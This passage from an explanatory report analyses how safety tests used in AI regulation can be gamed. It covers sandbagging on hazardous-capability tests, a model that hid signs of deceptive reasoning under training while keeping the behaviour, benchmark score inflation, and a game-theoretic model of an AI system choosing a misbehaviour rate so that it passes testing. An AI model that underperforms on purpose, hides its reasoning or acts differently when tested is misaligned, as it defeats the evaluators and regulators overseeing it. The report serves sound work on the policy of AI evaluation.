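Most of these cases concern capability rankings, where a high place attracts customers. Safety tests may create different incentives. A developer that needs a licence has no reason to score above the pass mark, and if the rule sets a separate mark for each hazard area, the developer has to reach all of them. Few legal consequences yet depend on a particular safety score, so developers have had little reason to game one for a regulator.

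Some safety tests also reward a low score. A regulator might test whether a system can help make a biological weapon, and restrict it if it does well. Underperforming on such a test may be easier than raising a score on an ordinary one, because the system only has to do less than it can. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* notes that if a system may be underperforming on purpose, a test can establish the least the system can do but not the most.

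Direct evidence on safety measures is more limited. Branford and Kraft describe RealToxicityPrompts, a test of hateful and toxic language that has become a standard part of many safety assessments despite known biases. An automated program scores each answer, so a developer could train its model to score well rather than to avoid harmful language. Branford and Kraft do not report that any developer has done so.

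*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes a closer case, an experiment in which training penalised OpenAI's o3 for visible signs of deceptive reasoning. The model eventually stopped showing these signs but kept the undesirable behaviour. This is evidence that a safety metric can become unreliable when training targets it, but it does not show how a company would respond to a regulator's licence or fine.

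### Gaming and ordinary optimisation

A score can also exceed real performance without anyone intending to mislead. Branford and Kraft consider it hard, if not impossible, to prove widespread intentional misconduct, and argue that practices that each company can defend may do harm when a whole industry adopts them. Their example is SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, where developers are thought to choose training examples that closely resemble the test. A developer may regard this as ordinary preparation, and its customers may get a better programming tool.

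A regulator can separate useful training from score inflation by testing the system on other tasks. Suppose new training raises the score by 20 points on the published test, 12 on fresh items of the same type, and 5 on a sample of real tasks. Then about 8 of the 20 points come from familiarity with the published items, 7 from skill at that type of test, and only 5 from an improvement that users will notice. The regulator cannot tell from this comparison whether the developer meant to inflate the score.

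To find out whether the incentive caused the inflation, the regulator would need a similar test with nothing at stake. Accidental leaks of test items into training data should inflate scores on both tests. If scores are 15 points too high on the test that decides licences but only 5 points too high on an equally old and public test that decides nothing, developers' response to the licence probably accounts for about 10 of those 15 points. The study of air monitors compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days using the same logic.

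The developer's intent matters if the regulator wants to punish cheating. To set a reward or a pass mark, the regulator only needs to know how far the score departs from true safety once money depends on the score.

The test may also have been poor from the start. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Such a test could fail to predict safety even without gaming or optimisation.

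### When the AI system also responds

Most of the models treat the company as the follower and its AI system as a product. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* analyses the system itself as a player. The system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, and does not need to be conscious or have desires.

Selection alone can produce such behaviour. In one experiment, researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from copying themselves too quickly, so they measured the rate of copying during test periods. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

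Treating the system as a player changes what a player can be assumed to know, because the company knows when a test is taking place but the system may be unable to tell a test from real use. Game theorists model this as imperfect recall, because the system has to act after release without knowing whether its test is already over.

The paper illustrates the difference with a developer that runs 1,000 tests on a system and releases it for 10,000 uses if it never misbehaves in them. A system that misbehaved at random 1 percent of the time would almost certainly fail. A strategic system that could always recognise a test would behave well until its release, so passing would be no evidence of how it would behave later.

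If the system cannot tell tests from real use, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. A higher rate would do more harm after release but make release less likely. In the simplest version, the best rate for the system is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing and, if released, leads it to misbehave about ten times in the 10,000 uses. Realistic tests therefore catch most such systems and limit the harm done by the rest. But if the system can sometimes recognise differences between tests and real use, running more tests may not improve the chance of catching it. Even a perfectly realistic test works only if the evaluator recognises harmful behaviour.

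A regulator can influence an AI system only through the company that decides how to train and test it, because the system itself cannot be fined or lose profits. The company may not know that its system behaves differently during testing, in which case both it and the regulator want to find out. Penalizing the company for reporting a bad test result could discourage it from looking, while a penalty for harm after release would give it a reason to make its tests realistic.

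The regulator can still announce its policy to the company, as a Stackelberg leader must. It can publish the rule and the probability of a test, as long as the system cannot tell which requests are part of a test. This condition is harder to meet with published benchmarks, because developers train AI systems on much of the internet, so the systems may recognise the test items.
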